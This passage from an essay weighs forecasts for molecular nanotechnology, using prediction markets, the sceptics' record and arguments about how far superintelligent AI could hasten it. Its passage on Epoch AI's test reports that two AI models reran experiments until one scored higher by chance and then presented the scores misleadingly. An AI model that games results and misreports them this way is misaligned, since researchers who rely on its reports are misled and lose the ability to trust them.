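Probabilities on forecasting websites are much higher than Snodin's. On Manifold, people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. In February 2026, the Manifold question *Will a complex nanoscale self-replicating assembler be developed before 2040?* stood at 53 per cent, with 36 traders.

To count, the assembler must copy itself within 72 hours with at least 99 per cent accuracy, and most of its working parts must measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. It needs only 1,000 atoms other than hydrogen, about as many as a strand of RNA 50 letters long. Someone could therefore win this bet without building anything like Drexler's machine, and one user asked whether existing work on RNA might already qualify.

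The Manifold question *Will complex atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* is closer to Drexler's proposal, since a yes requires stiff machines that work in a vacuum. In May 2026 the market's probability was 41 per cent, but only 13 people had traded.

Two Manifold questions about 2030 show how little such prices can mean. *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?* is about a basic system that assembles small molecules into useful products, and it stood at 14 per cent in November 2025. *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?* requires a far more advanced system that makes complex goods for $1,000 a kilogram or less, yet it stood at 13 per cent in May 2026.

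Anyone who built the advanced system would also have built the basic one, so the prices imply that if the basic system arrives by 2030, the advanced one almost certainly will too. That is very hard to believe. Each market had about 15 traders, and probably nobody bothered to correct the prices.

Manifold's *After a superintelligent AI is created, how long will it take* covers the time between superintelligence and the first assembler. In February 2026 it gave a 51 per cent chance to a wait of between 181 and 365 days, but only 1.5 per cent to the three months before that. The jump has no obvious engineering explanation, but the market had ten traders, so a single large bet could have caused it.

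Forecasters on Metaculus, which collects forecasts without betting, are also optimistic. In December 2024, 19 forecasters answering the question *Will molecular nanotechnology have been proven feasible by the following years?* together gave a 24 per cent chance for 2030, 56 per cent for 2040 and 77 per cent for 2050. Proving feasibility could be much easier than building a factory. Ten people answered another question, *When will the first medical treatment based on nanorobots happen?* (2023). Their middle estimate was June 2034, and together they gave a 29 per cent chance that the first treatment would come after 2040.

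One older prediction is also still open. The Foresight Institute reported that the British science historian James Burke expected self-copying, general-purpose "nanofabricators" to be widespread by 2042.

### How the sceptics did

Sceptics who said only that the machines would not come soon have been right about every predicted date that has passed. Edward Wolf, the first head of a national laboratory at Cornell for making very small devices, told Platt in 1993 that "we have no idea how to do 3-D assembly". That is still largely true of using machines to build with single molecules. But Wolf also said he had not considered Drexler's work important enough to read, so he was not well placed to judge its arguments.

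Sceptics who said the machines were impossible have a worse record. Reason describes an argument, common in the early 1990s, that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would prevent anyone from holding atoms in place or moving them. IBM's experiment with xenon atoms had already disproved it in 1989. Smalley's general argument about "fat" and "sticky" fingers has now also failed, though his doubts about how many reactions would work remain reasonable.

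Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering were more careful in a 2004 report. According to Open Philanthropy, they had found no peer-reviewed research suggesting that such machines were possible. That claim covered only the existing evidence, so it would remain true even if later experiments showed that the machines were possible.

Around 2010 British researchers tried to place carbon atoms on diamond and gave up, partly because they could not get reliable images of the surface. Some later sceptics read too much into this failure, and to people who followed the subject, mechanosynthesis seemed to have stalled. The Ottawa group then succeeded by building on silicon, which is easier to image, though it has not yet built on diamond either.

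A prediction that nobody will ever build a nanofactory can be proved wrong but not right, because even if nobody has built one by 2100, somebody could still do so in 2150. A prediction that names a year can be judged right or wrong once that year has passed. Comparing the two kinds of forecaster by counting their failures is therefore unfair to those who gave dates.

### One machine, five misses

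The five missed dates on the *Wired* panel are closer to one failed forecast than to five, because they were all about the same machine, the assembler. If each panellist had named the year by which an assembler was as likely as not to exist, and the forecasts had been independent, all five would have failed only about 3 per cent of the time. But a long enough delay in building the assembler would make every date wrong, so the five misses are weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

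The panel was also not a fair sample of expert opinion, because *Wired* chose people already interested in the subject, and a chemist who thought the idea was nonsense would have been less likely to take part. People also remember bold dates and forget cautious ones. Kurzweil's long list of predictions avoids some of this problem, but it is the record of one unusually confident man.

Still, nearly all of the predictions that missed were too early, including those by Birge and Brenner, who did not belong to Drexler's circle. When an enthusiast now says that assemblers are 15 years away, this record is a good reason to expect a longer wait unless something important has changed.

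The record is much weaker evidence about whether the machines will ever exist. Early predictions about AI also set dates that were much too soon. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers expected ten scientists to make a significant advance towards thinking machines in one summer. In 1965 the American researcher Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That had not happened by 1985, but AI continued to advance afterwards.

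## Would superintelligent AI bring these machines quickly?

Nearly everyone who gave a date for the assembler assumed that people would do the research. If superintelligent AI does it instead, past delays are a much weaker guide to future progress. The timing of a nanofactory would then depend on when such AI arrives and how much of the remaining work is thinking.

### A forecast about office work

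In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to come first, probably in 2027.

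Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR thinks Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that by November at less than 4 per cent. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters also warned that they had published in a hurry.

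The group has a decent record, though its forecasts have run early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent. Others have also shortened their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but notes that many people are sceptical. According to the *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute, people still set the research priorities at AI companies, and progress could slow down as well as speed up.

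The AI in the 2028 forecast could do all white-collar work, including designing a molecular tool and steering a microscope from a computer. Someone would still have to build the laboratory, and chemical reactions and the cooling of a cryostat would take as long as they do now. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although the forecasters want companies to slow it. So even if they are right about 2027, the date of the first nanofactory is still uncertain.

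### Ten million years of thinking

The simplest argument for speed is the amount of research such AI could do. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. One million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million researcher-years of thinking in a year. All human work on mechanosynthesis so far probably adds up to fewer than ten thousand researcher-years, an amount the copies would complete in about nine hours.

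A million copies would duplicate a lot of each other's work, but the comparison still shows how neglected the subject has been. Freitas and Merkle's group asked for a few million dollars a year. Most of the capabilities it listed as missing have had hardly any attention, and some may be easy to develop.

Mechanosynthesis is also better suited to simulation than medicine is. A cell contains thousands of kinds of molecule moving in water, whereas a tool and a surface in a vacuum involve a few hundred atoms. Physicists have known the equations for electrons since the 1920s, but they are hard to solve accurately enough. The calculations for the Ottawa experiments could not show which of two bonds would break first. If AI finds better methods of calculation, a designer could discard bad reactions without testing them on a microscope.

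Yudkowsky and Soares go further and guess that a superintelligence would need little testing of any kind. That might be right for a single reaction, but it is much harder to believe for a whole factory, where thousands of parts never made before would have to work together on the first attempt.

### Proteins first

Drexler's version of the argument starts with protein design, which AI can already do and which is the first step on the route he proposed in 1981. He predicts in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that, in the long chain of developments after that step, "Design will again be the bottleneck, and AI will again set the pace." If he is right about the bottleneck, faster design would bring these machines sooner.

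Protein design is getting faster. In October 2026 the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design and the chip company NVIDIA released RFD4-Proteina, a model that works out a protein's sequence and shape together with the shapes of the molecules it must interact with. According to UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026), it succeeds five to ten times as often as earlier models on computational benchmarks and generates candidates five to ten times faster. A doctoral student used it to design a pesticide-destroying enzyme in a few days. The enzyme works many times better than the student's previous best, which had taken months.

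Drexler's route needs proteins that act as machines, and those are at a much earlier stage. The most relevant so far is probably Tumbleweed, an artificial protein that walks along a strand of DNA. In *Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track*, Nilsson, Robertson and colleagues (2026) gave it three feet. Each foot grips its own short DNA sequence only when a particular chemical is present (tryptophan for one foot, cobalt for another, and a compound called SAM for the third). The track repeats the three sequences in a fixed order. A pump washes the walker with two of the chemicals at a time, so two feet hold on. When the mixture changes, the back foot lets go and the free foot lands in front. Each step is 16 nanometres, and reversing the order of the mixtures sends the walker backwards.

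Xinhua's *Scientists in Australia reveal first artificial protein motor capable of directional movement* (2026) quotes Paul Curmi, one of Tumbleweed's makers, as saying the motor can walk about 100 nanometres at about 1 nanometre a second. Kinesin, a natural motor that hauls cargo around cells, covers several hundred nanometres a second. Tumbleweed carries no cargo and does no chemistry, and a pump directs its steps.

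The project took two decades, according to Xinhua. An AI could presumably have produced the design much sooner, but most of what Nilsson and colleagues published is measurement. They had to check that each foot gripped only its own sequence, that a foot let go within seconds of losing its chemical, and that two feet together held for at least 30 seconds. Then they had to observe single molecules stepping. A better designer would have had fewer failures but would still have needed these measurements.

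They also built Tumbleweed from familiar proteins, because designing such parts from scratch is still difficult. In March, Wanasekara, Wagle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 AI methods in *Generative machine learning for protein design* and found that getting a protein to do the intended job "remains challenging". The methods have trouble with proteins outside the well-studied families and with using experimental results. RFD4-Proteina, released after that review, may have reduced the first problem. The second matters more for Drexler's route, because the design of each generation of machinery has to draw on results from the one before.

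Starting with soft machines made of proteins still looks sensible. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* points out that living things are full of working nanomachines, while decades of interest in the hard machines Drexler envisioned have produced very little that works. But this doesn't show that soft machines can build hard ones.

### What Amodei thinks intelligence can't hurry

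Amodei has every reason to talk up what AI can do, so his list of obstacles deserves attention. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he rejects the idea that superior minds would transform the world in days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He names five things that limit it:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at the rate they grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
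- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so that even a vast increase in computing power lets anyone predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People get in the way, through laws, clinical trials and habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Even so, he expects AI to produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. He thinks cleverer researchers could make these discoveries ten times as often, partly because many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

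He is "very skeptical" that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because too many things would have to go right the first time. But he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, since many lines of research can run in parallel. He expects human lifespan to double within that period and thinks longevity escape velocity may follow, but mind uploading will probably take longer.

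If a tenfold speed-up also applied to nanofactories, Hanson's old guess of 100 to 300 years would fall to 10 to 30 years. But the five limits affect chemistry in a vacuum differently from biology. Chaos hardly matters, because designers need to know only how far a part jitters on average. Legal restrictions also matter less, at least until someone wants to put the machines in a patient or fill a house with them.

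The lack of data may be a bigger obstacle. AlphaFold, the AI that predicts protein structures, learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. Experimenters have published only a few kinds of mechanical reaction, with at most a few hundred trials of each. Simulated data could fill some of the gap if the simulations are accurate, but checking that requires more experiments.

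### Robots, then smaller robots

Someone also has to build the laboratories and, later, the factories. In 2025 the research group Forethought published *The industrial explosion*, an analysis of how fast AI could expand physical industry. Nordmann and Brooks complained that such visions skip the steps between their starting assumptions and the results they promise, but this analysis gives three steps and a speed for each.

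In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI tells them how. The analysis argues that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Over five years, that would be growth of 58 per cent a year, whereas China averaged about 10 per cent in its fastest decades. Some of the increase could come from running factories day and night. A factory that now works one 40-hour shift a week could make about four times as much, and office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could fill the extra shifts. But steelworks, refineries and chip factories already run around the clock, so they would have to expand before everyone else could have ten times as much steel, fuel and electronics.

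In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. The analysis estimates that with existing physical technology, the whole system of robots and factories could copy itself about once a year. For comparison, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, by Hanson, puts the doubling time of the world economy at about a quarter of a million years for foragers, a thousand years for farmers and 15 years since industry began. Going from 15 years to one would be a smaller jump than either of the previous two. Two jumps are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that growth has sped up sharply before.

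The one-year figure depends heavily on construction time. Suppose industry devotes enough of its output to new plants that capacity would double every year if each plant started work immediately. If the plants take three years to build, roughly as long as a large chip factory, capacity doubles only about every 2.4 years. (The growth rate r satisfies r = a·e^(−rd), where a is the growth rate without delay and d is the delay.) AI could shorten construction or design robots that need fewer advanced chips, and it would have to do at least one of these to bring the doubling time close to a year.

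Nanotechnology is the third stage. According to the analysis, very small machines would eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. This argument is based partly on experience curves, which describe how costs fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. It is also based on biology, where fast copying already happens. Bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour.

To test the experience-curve argument, suppose that a million robots take a year to double in number, and that each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. After five years and about 18 doublings, the doubling time is down to a week and there are 260 billion robots. At 60 kilograms each, they weigh 16 billion tonnes, or about eight years of the world's present steel output, which is enormous but perhaps not absurd.

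If the doubling time improves by 10 per cent with each doubling, it takes about 37 doublings to fall to a week. By then the robots would weigh nearly 80 tonnes for every square metre of land on Earth. So weekly doubling depends on either faster learning or a switch to a quite different kind of machine long before the 37th doubling.

The switch to molecular machines is the hard part. Experience curves describe products that factories already make. A company that has built a billion humanoid robots will be very good at building them, but it won't have learned how to reload a molecular tool. The robots would help indirectly by building and staffing many laboratories. That could matter a lot and is a reason to expect more research, but we can't use it to estimate how quickly production would double for a machine that nobody has invented.

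In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill call the last stage "atomically precise manufacturing", Drexler's term. They discuss weekly doubling times and the limits that natural resources would set. One kilogram of nanorobots that doubled every week and used 10 kilowatts per kilogram would take about 37 weeks to reach Freitas's limit for the heat the planet can safely shed.

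A reader of *the industrial explosion* on the forum LessWrong suggested that engineered animals might come before nanotechnology. Fruit flies can double their total weight every one to three days without global supply chains. But they need food made by other organisms, and nobody knows how to breed flies that can build a factory. Still, nanofactories do have competitors. Drexler himself now calls physical technologies "secondary" to AI, because ordinary robots and automated research would bring many of the same benefits. If cheap robots supply most of what people want, people may be in less of a hurry to build smaller machines.

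### With and without an answer key

AI's greatest successes of 2026 came in mathematics. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An AI working on such a problem can try a step, learn almost at once whether it is valid, and try again millions of times.

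Experimental research gives slower and less certain answers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. At least two human experts worked on each problem under the same conditions, and the researchers compared the models with the expert who did best.

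The top model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the experts with 2.3 times less computing time (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost. Since December 2025 this measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months among the leading models. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers, so the results probably overstate the models' ability.

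The research group Epoch AI set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026). It asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, mostly by reusing older ideas, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved none. Both repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and then presented the scores misleadingly. Newer models that had probably read the human paper still did not match its result. But Owen and Bye describe recent progress as "exceptionally fast", so these results may soon be out of date.

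Mechanosynthesis resembles each kind of problem in some ways. A computer can check a blueprint for a gear against known physics, though less strictly than it can check a proof. A single reaction in the microscope resembles a TasteVal task because a scan afterwards usually shows whether it worked. But a scan is slower than a test score, and it is easier to misread because the microscope cannot distinguish one element from another. An AI that searched for flattering results, as the models in Epoch's test did, could seriously mislead researchers who relied on these scans.

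Repeating experiments also takes time. To show that a reaction fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, researchers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. At ten minutes per trial, one microscope running non-stop would need three weeks. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take one microscope 57 years, or a thousand microscopes three weeks. Robots that build microscopes would therefore greatly speed up this kind of experiment, but they would help less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

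### When only half the work gets fast

Suppose a nanofactory would take human researchers another 40 years, half of it spent on design and half on experiments, and that AI would make design a hundred times faster but experiments only twice as fast. Design would then fall from 20 years to about ten weeks, and experiments from 20 years to 10. The whole project would take 10.2 years, making it about four times faster. Making design a million times faster would save only about another ten weeks.

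Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job which cannot be speeded up soon dominates the total. The result depends heavily on how the work divides:

| Share of the 40 years that is design | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16.1 years |
| 50% | 10.2 years |
| 80% | 4.3 years |
| 95% | 1.4 years |

Drexler's remark about the bottleneck corresponds to a row near the bottom of the table. Tumbleweed and the Ottawa microscope suggest a higher row, though both are early projects in which people were still working out how to do the experiments. Amodei's tenfold speed-up for biology would require either that thinking made up about 82 per cent of the work or, with an even split between thinking and experiments, that experiments ran about five times faster instead of twice as fast.

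The 40 years are invented, and the other figures scale with them. If people working alone would need 300 years, the even split gives about 77 years. The halving is also a guess, but it is close to what Jaffe and Sherburn measured, since a model 2.3 times as efficient needs a little under half the experimental time. If that efficiency keeps doubling every few months and carries over from computer experiments to chemistry, a factor of two will soon look too low.

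Besides choosing experiments well, laboratories could save time by running them faster. If the 20 years of experiments were 240 month-long rounds, each of which had to wait for the last, better choices might cut this to 120 rounds, or ten years. If automated laboratories could also finish each round in a week, the work would take a little over two years. For the Ottawa method, that would mean making a new tool molecule, fixing it to a surface, cooling everything to 4 kelvin and running enough trials to trust the answer, all within seven days.
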